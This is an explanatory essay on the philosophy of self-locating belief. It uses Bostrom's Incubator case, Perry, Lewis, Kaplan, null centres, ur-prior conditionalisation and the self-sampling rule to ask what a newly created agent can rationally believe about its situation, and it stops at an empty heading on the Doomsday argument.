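# What a newly started agent can know about its own situation

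## An agent's first moment and the language of self-locating belief

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about one's own place in the world, such as who one is, where one is, and what time it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) contrasts them with beliefs about how the world is in itself. Most people rarely need to distinguish the two kinds, because they can locate themselves from memory and familiar surroundings. An agent that has just begun to exist lacks both. It has evidence but no earlier beliefs to revise, and for all it can tell, another agent may be in exactly the same state. Philosophers disagree about what such an agent should believe, and they mostly argue the question using small, artificial cases.

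One of these cases is Incubator, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. The machine has no mind and does not count as an agent. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates one agent, in a dark cell numbered 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates two agents, in separate dark cells numbered 1 and 2. Each agent knows all of this from the moment it exists, but not how the coin landed.

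You find yourself in one of the cells. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads? A little later the lights come on, and you see that you are in cell 1. How confident should you be now?

Bostrom's original differs from this version in ways that don't affect the problem. It reverses the labels, so tails creates one man and heads creates two, and the agents discover the colour of their beards instead of a cell number. Numbered rooms appear in a variant later in the same chapter. The chapter also accidentally swaps heads and tails in some of its prose, but not in its formulas.

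The chapter sets out three ways of answering the two questions, and no two of them agree on both. This is surprising because the case is so simple. The coin is fair, the number of agents on each outcome is fixed, and everybody knows everything except how the coin fell and which agent they are. So the disagreement must be about not knowing which agent one is, and the first step is to explain what kind of ignorance that is.

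### What a complete description leaves out

Suppose the coin landed tails and both agents receive a full and accurate description of their world, including the coin, the machine, both cells and everything that happens in them. Each agent now knows that there is someone in cell 1 and someone in cell 2. But if the two have had the same experiences so far, neither can tell from the description which one it is.

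The best-known example of this kind of ignorance comes from Perry (1979), *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. Perry recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper, stopped, and straightened the sack in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped because he came to believe something more, which he could express only by saying "I am making a mess".

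Perry argues that no other term can replace "I" in explaining why he stopped. The belief that John Perry is making a mess explains it only if he also believed that he was John Perry, and stating that second belief requires "I" again. Descriptions have the same problem. If he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, he would still have needed to believe that he himself was that philosopher. He might also have forgotten that he had shaved that morning, and then the description would not fit him even though his belief that he was making a mess was true. The same applies to times. A professor who has known all morning that the department meeting starts at noon gets out of his chair only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*.

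Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes an extreme case in which two gods know exactly which possible world they inhabit. A possible world is a complete way for things to be. One god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. They have no more facts about the world to learn, but either would know more than he does now if he found out which god he was. Once the two agents in the tails world have their full description, they are in much the same position.

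Lewis's remedy is to treat believing something as ascribing a property to oneself. He had previously held that the object of a belief is a proposition, understood as a set of possible worlds. On that view, to believe that the coin landed tails is to place oneself among the inhabitants of the tails worlds. But a set of worlds includes either all of a world's inhabitants or none of them, so it cannot include the tails agent in cell 1 while leaving out the other tails agent. Self-ascription can make this distinction, because being in cell 1 is a property even though it matches no proposition. The new account also still covers every belief the old one did, since each proposition has exactly one matching property, that of inhabiting a world where the proposition holds. Lewis calls the self-ascription of properties belief *de se* (about oneself) and treats ordinary belief about the world, belief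 *de dicto*, as a special case of it.

Lewis argues that even if a god knows exactly which world is his, he may not know which of its two mountains he lives on. This answers a possible defense of the older view, which is that each god is ignorant of the world after all. According to this defense, there could be a second world with all the same qualities as the first, except that the two gods have changed places, and the god on the tallest mountain may not know which of the two worlds is his.

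Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher of language and belief, does not accept this. As Schwarz explains Stalnaker's view, someone could know every qualitative truth without knowing who they are, but a complete description would also specify which individual is which, and anyone who knew all of that would know who they are. This works only if each individual has an essence beyond its qualities and knows, without needing evidence, that this essence is its own. That is a lot to assume about an agent that has been in a dark cell for one second, though Stalnaker's view is about what the content of a belief is and does not depend on how easily an agent could come to believe it.

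Perry instead kept propositions as the things believed and distinguished them from the state a person is in when believing them. Two people who both think "I am in cell 1" are in the same state but believe different propositions, one about each of them. Lewis thought this account worked as well as his own but was unnecessarily complicated.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, think the whole category of self-locating belief is a mistake. They argue that the supermarket story has the same form as one in which someone looks for Clark Kent and keeps walking past Superman. They also deny that beliefs with "I" in them are needed to explain action. If two friends both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire and both want Mike to roll on the ground, Mike rolls because he is the one who can. This account of action applies less to Incubator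 than to the supermarket story, because Perry's evidence for a new belief was a change in his behaviour, while in the dark cell nobody has done anything yet and the ignorance is part of the set-up.

### Centres

Assigning probabilities to self-locating beliefs requires a list of the possibilities they distinguish. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2021) use *centres*, where a centre is an agent, at a time, in a possible world. A property is then the set of centres whose agent has that property at that time. Lewis found a version of this older idea in W. V. Quine, who had considered a cat running from a dog and hoping to reach a roof. The cat wants to be in a certain position in the world, not just for some such world to be actual, since a world with many similar cats may contain one on the roof and another in the dog's jaws.

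A centre includes a time because an agent can be unsure what time it is even when they know a lot about their situation. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows which night he is lying awake and knows in outline how the whole night goes, but still wonders what time it is. The Sleeping Beauty problem, set out in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (2024), is similar to Incubator but involves one person at two times. Incubator needs only one centre per agent, for a total of three, if every agent lasts equally long and can tell whether the lights have come on yet.

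| Centre | Coin | Cell | Live in the dark? | Live after seeing "1"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | heads | 1 | yes | yes |
| T1 | tails | 1 | yes | yes |
| T2 | tails | 2 | yes | no |

The last two columns depend on the agent's *total evidence*, which is everything it has to go on at that moment. A centre is *live* if it is compatible with the total evidence, and Isaacs and colleagues call the others dead. An agent in the dark cell has not yet seen a number, but it still has evidence, because it knows that it exists, that it is in the dark, how the machine works and what a fair coin is.

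The table is also built on the assumption that the agent's evidence includes the fact that it is an agent, which Isaacs and colleagues make explicit for their own framework. Every row is a position that somebody occupies, so no row represents the possibility that the coin landed heads and the agent does not exist. Some writers add a row for that possibility, called a null centre.

Richard Holton makes a related complaint in *Primitive Self-Ascription*. Lewis took self-ascription to be basic. For him, ascribing a property to oneself is a different kind of act from ascribing one to somebody else. Holton thinks that restating Lewis in terms of centres tends to obscure this, and that recognising it raises problems, including the need for an almost Cartesian starting point. It seems an outsider could draw up a list of triples, but it becomes a list of the agent's own possibilities only if the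 agent can already think "one of these is me".

### Credence and conditionalisation

A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty that something is true and 0 is certainty that it is false. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, gives the two norms at the core of the Bayesian account of rational belief. The first is that credences should be probabilities. They are never negative, a logical truth gets 1, and the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the two credences whenever A and B cannot both be true. The second is about learning. Define the conditional probability of A given B, where $cr(B)$ is above zero, as

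$$cr(A \mid B) = \frac{cr(A \wedge B)}{cr(B)}$$

*Conditionalisation* is the rule that an agent that gets new evidence E should move from its old credence in A to $cr(A \mid E)$. The agent rules out the possibilities that E excludes and scales up its credences in the rest, in proportion, until they add to 1.

In Incubator, let the agent's credences in the dark be $h$ for H1, $a$ for T1 and $b$ for T2, with $h + a + b = 1$. The answer to the first question is $h$. When the agent sees the number 1, T2 drops out, and its credence in heads becomes

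$$\frac{h}{h+a} = \frac{h}{1-b}$$

This is bigger than $h$ whenever $h$ and $b$ are both above zero. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion without algebra. If the agent had seen a 2, it would have been certain of tails, so seeing a 1 has to count at least a little towards heads. Anyone who gives both questions the same nonzero answer must therefore either have no credence in being in cell 2 or give up conditionalisation for this step.

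Conditionalisation has a known difficulty with self-locating belief, because it can never lower a credence once it has raised it to 1. In Meacham's example, a person watching an accurate clock is certain at 9:00 that it is 9:00, but should no longer be certain of it a minute later. Lewis wrote in 1979 that replacing worlds with centred worlds would change very little in decision theory, and he later acknowledged in a footnote that it takes more work than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is now general agreement that the standard updating rules need amending or supplementing, whichever account of self-locating belief one prefers. The difficulty arises with beliefs whose truth changes over time. The truth of "I am in cell 1" does not change while nobody moves, so the step from the first question to the second is about as safe as any use of the rule on self-locating beliefs.

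Conditionalisation does not explain where $h$, $a$ and $b$ come from, because it computes new credences from old ones, and an agent at its first moment has no old ones.

### Two things called a prior

In Bayesian usage, a "prior" is usually the credence someone had before the latest evidence arrived. For a starting agent, the word can mean two different things. One is its *starting credence*, which it has at its first moment, when it already has some evidence. $h$, $a$ and $b$ are starting credences. The other is the *ur-prior*, a set of probabilities that encodes what supports what before any evidence.

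Meacham brings in the ur-prior partly because of agents like this one. He is discussing what it means for evidence to support a hypothesis. A natural suggestion is to compare the agent's credence with what it was before the evidence came in, but that fails for anyone who came into existence with the evidence already in hand, since there is no "before" to look at. He notes that some popular accounts of evidence allow for exactly such subjects. One of them, from Lewis's later work, takes a subject's evidence to be the set of possibilities in which her perceptual experience and memory are just as they actually are. Replacing the earlier credence with an ur-prior $up$ gives a different rule, ur-prior conditionalisation:

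$$cr(A) = up(A \mid E)$$

Here E is the agent's total current evidence. The rule does not use any earlier credence, so an agent can apply it at its first moment as easily as at any other.

What kind of thing is $up$, though? Meacham lists four common candidates:

- the credences the agent should have if it had no evidence
- the agent's initial credences
- the agent's evidential standards
- any function that stands in the right relation to the agent's credences and evidence over time

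Meacham then drops the first as a separate option, because all the others already imply that an agent with no evidence should have credences equal to its ur-prior. Each of the remaining three has a "bare" form and a "loaded" form. The loaded form adds further requirements of rationality, such as a rule that ties credences to known chances. Of these six versions, he finds loaded evidential standards the most promising.

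The choice among these readings is rather technical for an agent that has existed for years, but it makes a large difference for one at its first moment. If the ur-prior is the agent's initial credence, the bare form of the rule requires almost nothing of an agent in the dark cell. Its starting credence must equal itself conditional on the evidence, and any starting credence that gives the evidence probability 1 meets that condition. The fourth reading is no more demanding, because the agent's record covers only one moment and a great many functions stand in the right relation to it. Only evidential standards, or one of the loaded versions, could give the agent in the dark cell a reason to prefer one set of credences to another.

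Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell also don't treat the ur-prior as something anyone once believed. The priors they need for cosmology have to be unopinionated about whether there is life, or whether there are any agents, and they find it difficult to make sense of an agent, even a highly idealised one, whose evidence is so limited that it has no opinion on either question. The same applies to the incubator, where no agent started outside the world, with its credence split evenly between the machine making one agent and making two, and then found itself inside.

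The claim that the agent in the dark has "learned nothing" about the coin can mean two things. It can mean that the agent's credence has not changed since some earlier time, which is trivially true because there was no earlier time. It can also mean that the agent's total evidence, including the fact that it exists, favours neither outcome relative to the ur-prior. This second claim is substantial, and some people who agree on everything in the set-up reject it.

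Isaacs and colleagues assign ur-priors only to worlds, described in general terms that don't specify which individual is which. In Incubator, the natural choice is to base these priors on the fair coin, with 1/2 for the heads world and 1/2 for the tails world. But the agent needs three probabilities, one for each row of the table, and the coin provides only two.

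## What an agent can be certain of when it starts

The table of centres in Incubator depends on the agent being certain that it occupies one of the three rows and that it is in the dark. It also depends on the agent knowing about the coin and the machine without having had time to find out about them. Some of these assumptions could be false, and the agent could hardly doubt some of them even if they were. It also matters whether an assumption belongs to the ur-prior or to the agent's evidence, because only evidence can raise the probability of one outcome of the coin above what the ur-prior gives it.

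### "I am here now"

Kaplan (1979) points out in *On the Logic of Demonstratives* that anyone who understands the sentence "I am here now" knows it is true whenever someone says it. But what the speaker says with it is contingent, because the speaker could easily have been somewhere else.

Kaplan explains this by separating two kinds of meaning. The *content* of a sentence is what it says on a particular occasion. Its *character* is the rule that fixes the content from the context, which consists of an agent, a time, a position and a world. The rule for "I" picks out the agent of the context. When Kaplan says "I am here now" in Los Angeles on April 21, 1973, the content is roughly that David Kaplan is in Los Angeles on that date, which is false in many possible worlds. But it is true in the world where he says it, because Kaplan requires the agent of a context to be at its position at its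 time. A sentence is *valid* in his logic if it is true in every context, so a valid sentence such as "I am here now" need not be necessary, or true in every possible world.

"I exist" works the same way in Kaplan's logic. It is valid because every context has an agent, but it is not necessary because a possible world can have no individuals, and therefore no contexts.

The agent in the dark cell can be certain of "I am here now," but this certainty is of very little use to it. If the coin landed tails, both agents can think the sentence and be right, though the contents of their thoughts differ. Neither learns its cell number this way. The sentence is true at H1, T1 and T2, so it gives the agent no reason to shift credence among them.

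The first of two kinds of apparent exception involves recordings. On Kaplan's theory "I am not here now" is always false, but *Shifty Characters* notes that people commonly judge it true when an answering machine plays it back. Stevens (2020) describes the general problem as one of displaced communications, where the agent of a message has left by the time an audience comes across it. *On detonating the metasemantics of indexicals in answering machine cases* considers someone who leaves a note on the door saying that he is out. It is hard to say whether he says so when he writes the note, each time somebody reads it, or the whole time it is up. All of these cases depend on a gap between making the message and receiving it. An agent's present thought about itself has no such gap, although a note that a maker leaves for the agent does.

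The other exception is an agent with no position. Kaplan remarks that if such agents are allowed, "I am here" is no longer valid, whereas "I exist" still is. Ismael and Pollock (2006), in *So You Think You Exist?*, describe a robot that might be an example. It sees a room through cameras in the corners of the ceiling, its electronics are in a box on the ceiling, and its hands move around on small carts. It has no single point of view and doesn't need beliefs about where it is. If asked, it would answer that physical location doesn't apply to it. Saying that the robot is spread around the room leaves it unclear whether to include the power plant that supplies its electricity.

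### Certainty about an experience

Whether an agent can be certain of "I am having this experience" depends on how it identifies the experience. If "this" just points to whatever experience the agent is having, the thought is much like "I am here now": true whenever the agent thinks it, but uninformative. If the agent describes the experience, for example as one of darkness, the thought is more informative, but the agent can get it wrong.

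When an agent is aware of a state from the inside, it apparently can't be wrong about whose state it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone in a tangle of bodies who sees a broken arm and concludes "I have a broken arm", when the arm is somebody else's. By contrast, someone who feels a pain and judges "I am in pain" might be wrong that the sensation is a pain, but not about whose sensation it is. Philosophers call this *immunity to error through misidentification*. François Recanati explains it by saying that the content of the second judgement is just the property of being in pain, so there is no identification to get wrong.

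If that is correct, it also explains why this immunity doesn't help the agent locate itself. Each of the two agents in the tails world is right that the darkness it experiences is its own, but neither can tell from this whether it is in cell 1 or cell 2. The description "dark" is evidence, since it rules out centres where the lights are on, but it is also the part of the judgment that can be mistaken.

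### Certain of existing, with an uncertain ur-prior

An agent that considers whether it exists will always find that it does. Its existence may still be evidence for something, as Kaplan's distinction suggests. "I exist" is true in every context, but it may be false in some of the possibilities that an ur-prior covers.

Isaacs and colleagues represent this with three cards, marked Zero, One and Two. Someone draws a card by a fair chance process. If it is Zero, there will be no agents. If it is One or Two, there will be exactly that many people, each in a black room. Each card has an ur-prior of 1/3.

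These probabilities can't all be spread over centres. The One world has one centre and the Two world has two, but the Zero world has none to which its 1/3 could be assigned. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues use a model in which a centre is always a person at a time in a world, and the probability of a world is the sum of the probabilities of its centres. This works well enough for their coin-toss cases, where somebody exists either way. With the cards, it would give Zero a probability of 0 before anyone had any evidence, even though the draw is fair.

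The solution Isaacs and colleagues propose is to give every world one extra position, the null centre, which stands for that world being actual and one's not being an agent in it. The Zero world's 1/3 goes on its null centre. In the other two worlds, the probability can be shared between the null centre and the people, and there is more than one way to do this:

| Centre | Card | Who one is | First split | Second split |
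|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z0 | Zero | not an agent | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| O0 | One | not an agent | 0 | 1/6 |
| O1 | One | the only person | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| T0 | Two | not an agent | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | Two | one of the two people | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| T2 | Two | the other person | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Both splits respect the fair draw, since each card's rows add up to 1/3. The first gives being an agent a prior probability of 2/3, and the second gives it 1/2. Then suppose you find yourself in a black room. You rule out all three null centres and scale up the rest, and your credence that you are an agent is 1 on either split. But the splits disagree about the card. On the first, your credence in One is

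$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/6+1/6}=\frac{1}{2}$$

and on the second it is

$$\frac{1/6}{1/6+1/6+1/6}=\frac{1}{3}$$

The first split follows the self-sampling rule, which divides a world's probability among the agents in it. The second follows the self-indication rule, which gives more probability to worlds with more agents like you.

So an agent can be certain at every moment that it exists, even though the ur-prior gives its existence a probability below 1. The agent's own credence was never 2/3 or 1/2. Its existence is part of its evidence, but it didn't discover this the way it might discover its cell number.

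The cards don't determine how much probability the null centres should get in worlds that do contain people. The row O0 stands for the thought "There is exactly one person, and it isn't me", and Isaacs and colleagues admit that how to assign a prior to it is mysterious. The draw has a known chance of producing one person, but no specified chance of that person being you. Asking what you would have been otherwise doesn't help. Some philosophers, called contingentists, think you might have been nothing at all. Necessitists think you would have been something, though perhaps something without thoughts, feelings or a location. On either view you would not have been an agent, which is all the null centre requires. The null centres also depend on what is possible according to the ur-prior, so proving that you could not in fact have failed to exist would not automatically remove them.

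Like the Incubator table, the model assumes that an agent's evidence includes the fact that it is an agent. Ismael and Pollock give a reason to doubt this assumption.

### A robot that has to believe it exists

Ismael and Pollock consider what a designer would have to put into a robot for it to think roughly as well as people do. To plan, a chess program only needs to put board positions in order and keep track of which one is current. A robot in unpredictable surroundings also needs a symbol for the place it perceives from, because it has to locate objects before it knows any that could serve as landmarks. It needs a symbol for itself too, because many of its goals are about itself, and to plan it has to judge what it can do and remember what happened when it did similar things before. A description such as "the first type 17 robot constructed" could replace this symbol only if the designer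 could guarantee that exactly one thing would fit the description wherever the robot went.

The symbol "I" connects the robot's perceptions, goals and actions. According to Ismael and Pollock, it can do this whether or not it stands for anything. The designer installs hardware and a program but never adds a self. The robot will nevertheless conclude "I exist", because this follows from ordinary beliefs such as "there is an apple in front of me", and it would be irrational for it to conclude otherwise. It can also repeat Descartes's argument "I think, therefore I exist". Ismael and Pollock say the argument fails for the robot, since the program can produce the computational equivalent of "I exist" without anything having the thought. They ask why people should be any more confident about themselves.

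Ismael and Pollock think "I" can't simply stand for the robot's body, because that conflicts with what such an agent would believe about itself. People take themselves to be at the point they see from, somewhere behind the eyes. A creature with its eyes on long stalks might take itself to be three feet in front of its head, where there might be only air. The robot with hands on carts might get new hands every night and remember using the old ones, in which case it can't be its hands. So if "I" stands for anything, it stands for something non-physical, but the designer installed nothing non-physical.

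An agent's apparent location is weak evidence of what its "I" stands for. Ismael and Pollock say there would be nothing obviously wrong with an agent that located itself six inches to the left of the point it sees from, which suggests that a designer could choose the location for convenience. They also compare "I" to the pointer on a GPS map, which we could take to stand for itself, for the device or for the device's location, because no fact decides between these. Suppose that no fact decides whether "I" stands for the robot's body, its control box or the whole running system. All of these exist, so "I exist" is true whichever one we choose. Ismael and Pollock would reply that a symbol stands for nothing unless the facts determine what it stands for. That seems too strict, since few people conclude that a mountain's name stands for nothing, even though there may be no fact about exactly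 where the mountain ends.

Kaplan's logic can't settle the matter, because it defines every context as having an existing agent, and Ismael and Pollock question whether the robot provides a context at all. They conclude that there are no selves, a view they call *nolipsism*. They think the argument for it is rather strong, but they don't endorse it, and they say that our rules of reasoning make it impossible for us to accept.

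Ismael and Pollock's argument is more convincing as an account of why an agent believes "I exist" than as a reason to think the belief is false. A designer would have to build the robot to reach this belief whatever "I" turned out to stand for, so the robot's confidence does not show that it has detected a self. The robot cannot rationally doubt the belief, but that is a fact about how it reasons. Incubator requires only the weaker claim that a system with this evidence is running in one of the cells. Ismael and Pollock grant that the robot's body exists, and their argument removes no row from the table.

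### What a maker installs

An agent in Incubator knows from its first moment that the coin is fair. It has not watched any tosses, so the machine must have given it this information. A maker could install other things in the same way, such as a task description, memories, or a copy of the agent's program. All of these can be false, and whether the agent can doubt them depends on how the maker installs them.

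An agent's maker could build in a model of the surroundings as if it were known a priori, but Ismael and Pollock call such an agent brittle. Suppose it identifies itself by a built-in description and locates everything it sees relative to the thing described. If it then learns that nothing fits the description, all its earlier judgements about what it saw are defeated. Built-in probabilities have a related problem. The maker can set a starting credence to 1, but that does not make the claim justified before any evidence. If the agent changes its credences only by conditionalising, it will also never correct that one.

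Alternatively, the agent can treat what it finds in its memory as evidence, conditionalising on having a note that says the coin is fair rather than on the coin being fair. Suppose the machine installs the note "You are in cell 1" in every agent it makes, including the one in cell 2, and that the agent's credences apart from the note are 1/2 for H1 and 1/4 each for T1 and T2. If the agent takes the content of the note as known, it rules out T2, and its credence in heads rises to 2/3. If it knows that every agent gets this note and conditionalises only on having it, it rules out nothing, and its credence in heads stays at 1/2. The two methods agree if the machine only installs true notes.

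But the agent would need some way to know which kind of machine it came from. If it has another note about that, the same question arises about the second note. At some point the agent has to rely on how probable the ur-prior makes it that notes like these are true. So installed information is evidence, but how much the agent should trust it depends partly on the ur-prior.

Memories are a harder case because an agent can hardly do without them. Ismael and Pollock argue that memory must give us some justification for believing what we seem to remember, although other evidence can defeat it. Otherwise we would have no access to the past, since we need memory even to judge whether testimony is reliable. This argument is awkward to apply to an agent that started a second ago. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) describes someone who is copied five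 times while asleep and then killed. Each copy wakes up with all of the original's memories and takes them to be about his own past. The memories may be accurate, but a copy could reasonably doubt that the events happened to him, whereas nobody can be mistaken about whose pain they are feeling now.

An agent's program controls how it thinks, but the agent doesn't necessarily know what the program is. Even if the maker stores a complete listing of the code, the agent can't learn from the listing alone that the program is its own, just as it can't learn from a full description of the tails world which cell it is in. The maker would have to install that belief separately, and it could be false if, say, the maker later changed the code and left the old listing in place.

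### Whether an agent can tell what its evidence is

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows what evidence it has. Isaacs and colleagues' model doesn't require this assumption. They call one centre *accessible* from another if one's evidence at the second leaves open that one is at the first. Many people assume that when one centre is accessible from another, one has the same evidence at both, which amounts to assuming that one can always tell what one's evidence is.

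The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that a person's evidence is what they know, and on this view the assumption fails. It is common to say that a person with hands knows they are not a handless brain in a vat that has misleading experiences of having hands. If so, their evidence rules out being in the vat. But for all the brain knows, it might have hands. So the centre with hands is accessible from the vat, but not the other way round.

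Suppose these are the only two centres and each has a prior of 1/2. The person with hands should be certain of having hands, while the brain should have a credence of 1/2 that it has hands. Each credence is the correct response to that agent's evidence, but the brain can't work out which one is correct for it. If it could tell that its evidence left both possibilities open, it could infer that it was in the vat, because the person's evidence rules out being in the vat.

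Azhar, Guth and Namjoo avoid this asymmetry by starting from what an observer believes. They want to know how to test theories of a universe so large that it may contain many observers with the same beliefs. An observer can't determine her exact physical state, and she can't be completely sure of her own thought processes because she has to rely on them to examine them. They therefore define her *subjective state* at an instant as the set of all properties she then believes she and her surroundings have. This includes her memories and her beliefs about how she thinks, and any of it may be false.

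Two observers in the same subjective state count as alike even if one is right about nearly everything and the other is a brain in a vat. In the two-centre example, if the person with hands and the brain have all the same beliefs, each should treat both positions as possible. Being in the same subjective state is a symmetric relation by definition, and Azhar and colleagues add that it is objective, since an outsider with access to both minds could check whether it holds. Some philosophers think we can tell that we are not brains in vats. Azhar and colleagues set that view aside because some of the theories they want to test predict large numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form briefly by chance with false impressions of a world around them.

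The definition handles the note from the machine sensibly. An agent in cell 2 that falsely believes it is in cell 1 still counts among the possible positions of anyone with that belief, so the mistake doesn't remove T2 from the table. But the definition doesn't guarantee that agents can tell what state they are in. To work out which observers share her subjective state, an observer needs an accurate picture of her own beliefs, and she can check that picture only with the same thought processes. An outsider could identify those observers correctly in a case where she could not. The definition does ensure that observers with the same beliefs should have the same credences, contrary to Williamson's account of evidence.

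### Judging theories only by what is certain

Since so little is certain, one might decide to rely only on what is certain. Azhar and colleagues attribute a version of this idea to the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, and call it the *Principle of Required Certainty*. Suppose a measurement gives us some data. If we trust our analysis, all we know for certain about the universe is that these data occur in it at least once. According to the principle, we should judge theories only by how well they predict that fact.

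Azhar and colleagues strongly disagree. If 1.5 million people each toss a fair coin 20 times, every number of heads from 0 to 20 will probably turn up. So we learn almost nothing from the fact that somebody got a particular result, but anyone who tossed 20 heads in a row would have reason to suspect their coin. In a large enough universe nearly every result occurs somewhere, and if that were all a theory had to predict, it would be almost impossible to reject a theory by observation. Azhar and colleagues also point out that when a theory makes a result very improbable, the experimenters who got it don't rescue the theory by supposing that they are the rare people who would. People can also use probabilities when they are uncertain. Someone who sees a tornado coming has to estimate where it is likely to go before deciding which way to run.

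These arguments show that the principle has consequences that are hard to accept. Hartle and Srednicki could accept them and say that theories of very large universes are hard to test. A more direct objection is that the principle doesn't pick out what is most certain. When the lights come on in Incubator and you see a 1, you can be sure that someone has seen a 1, but only because you have seen it yourself. You are equally certain of both claims, but they bear on the coin differently, because "someone sees a 1" is true whether it landed heads or tails, while "I see a 1" rules out T2. Keeping only the first claim would require a reason unrelated to certainty, such as the view that who you are has no bearing on what the world is like.

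## The view that existence is given: the self-sampling rule

The *self-sampling rule* is perhaps the simplest way to get three probabilities for Incubator from the coin's two. It keeps the coin's probability for each world and divides it equally among the agents in that world. People who hold this view think that an agent's existence alone is no evidence about whether other agents exist alongside it.

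Bostrom defends the view in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a later chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. He imagines an angel waiting for news of the physical world. A messenger picks someone at random from all possible observers, checks whether that observer exists, and reports back. If the observer exists, the angel has reason to think the world is crowded, since a crowded world is more likely to contain whoever the messenger picked. But the angel could have learned that the observer did not exist, whereas you could never have learned that about yourself. He adds that only actual observers ever think of themselves as samples. So he thinks you should treat yourself as drawn from the observers who actually exist at some time, rather than from all possible ones.

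### The rule and its answers in Incubator

Isaacs and colleagues state the rule as a recipe for ur-priors. For any centre $i$ in world $w$, leaving aside the null centre,

$$\Pr(i \mid w) = \frac{1}{n(w)}$$

where $n(w)$ is the number of such centres in $w$. Once the agent conditionalises on its evidence, its credence in a world is proportional to

$$\Pr(w) \times \frac{\text{live centres in } w}{n(w)}$$

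In Incubator, H1 gets 1/2, and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each. All three are live in the dark, so the agent's credence in heads is 1/2. When it sees the number 1, T2 drops out and its credence in heads becomes

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/4}=\frac{2}{3}$$

Every agent in the heads world is in cell 1, but only half of those in the tails world are, so being in cell 1 is evidence for heads.

To support the rule, *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* begins with a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety blue on the outside and ten red, with one prisoner in each. Most people Bostrom has asked agree that a prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. The philosopher John Leslie has a similar case spread over time, in which three people get an emerald in one century and five thousand others get one several centuries later. If you have an emerald and don't know which of the two centuries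 you are in, you should bet on the later one.

These cases support dividing a world's probability equally among its agents. Because the number of people in them is fixed, they don't show that the world should keep its initial probability. *Antropocentric Bias* makes a related point by replacing Leslie's people with green balls. If you have a ball from one of two groups, it more likely came from the larger group. This is true even if none of the things sampled is an observer, so the emerald case may only illustrate ordinary sampling. Incubator is harder because the coin also determines how many agents there are.

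### Which agents count

The number $n(w)$ includes dead centres, so the self-sampling rule, unlike the self-indication and compartmentalised rules, depends on what counts as a centre. Isaacs and colleagues ask whether pangolins, ants, ant colonies and supercomputers count. The *reference class* is Bostrom's term for the set that one should treat oneself as drawn from.

Suppose that tails puts a rock in cell 2 instead of an agent, and you learn that you are in cell 1. The rock is not in the reference class, since nobody could wonder whether they were the rock, so each world has one centre and your credence in heads is 1/2. If tails put an agent in cell 2, your credence would be 2/3. Your credence therefore depends on what tails would put in cell 2, even though you know you are not there. If tails would put a chimpanzee or a Neanderthal there, your credence depends on whether they belong in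 the reference class, and Bostrom's chapter leaves such borderline cases open.

The choice of reference class matters much less when the number of observers is the same under every hypothesis. If polar bears occupy ten of the ninety blue cells in the dungeon, and you know you are not a bear, your credence that you are in a blue cell is 80/90 whether or not the reference class includes bears.

### From observers to observer-moments

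In *Observation Selection Theory*, another chapter of the book, Bostrom replaces observers with *observer-moments*, which are brief stretches of an observer's existence, for much the same reason that a centre includes a time. He describes a man who cannot form lasting memories and is the only observer who will ever exist. The man spends two hours in Room 1 and then one in Room 2, and posters in both rooms explain the arrangement. It seems he should always be 2/3 confident that he is in Room 1, but a rule that samples only observers cannot give this answer because there is only one observer to sample.

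The moments have to be equally long, and Bostrom suggests measuring their length by the amount of thought and experience they contain. By this measure, if two similar minds ran on computers of different speeds, the faster one would have more moments per second.

With observer-moments, an agent can also change its reference class over time. Suppose each agent in Incubator spends one hour in the dark and one hour with the lights on, and each hour counts as one moment. The heads world has two moments and the tails world has four. Each world has exactly one moment at which an agent knows it is in cell 1. If all moments are in the same class, the probability of being at such a moment is 1/2 given heads and 1/4 given tails, which again makes the credence in heads 2/3. But if the class contains only moments at which an agent knows it is in cell 1, both probabilities are 1 and the credence in heads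 is 1/2.

With this narrower class the agent answers 1/2 in the dark and 1/2 after seeing its number. As we saw earlier, no agent can give both answers and conditionalise on the number. Bostrom accepts this. He argues that the agent need not keep the conditional credences it had in the dark, because it does more than gain a fact when the lights come on. The thought "at this moment I don't know my cell number" was true in the dark and no longer is, and "this moment" now refers to a different moment.

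This reply proves too much unless Bostrom adds something to it. Anyone who learns a fact is no longer at a moment of not knowing it, and we don't usually think this lets them ignore what they previously thought the fact would show. Bostrom claims only that his argument makes the narrower class permissible. He uses that class because the wider one has consequences he finds hard to believe.

He also shows that the class can't be as narrow as possible. Suppose two theories are equally probable and each implies three observers. On the first theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard. On the second, one has a black beard and two have white beards. You have a black beard. If your class includes all three observers, your credence in the first theory is 2/3, which seems right. If it includes only observers who can't tell themselves apart from you, your credence stays at 1/2, because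 you then learn no more from "I have a black beard" than from "someone has a black beard". Choosing this narrow class would also make theories of very large universes almost impossible to test, as the Principle of Required Certainty does.

Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class within these limits will always be partly subjective, as he thinks the choice of ordinary priors is. An agent that starts without knowing its situation can still use the rule, but the rule alone doesn't determine what the agent should believe once it learns more.

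### The Doomsday argument

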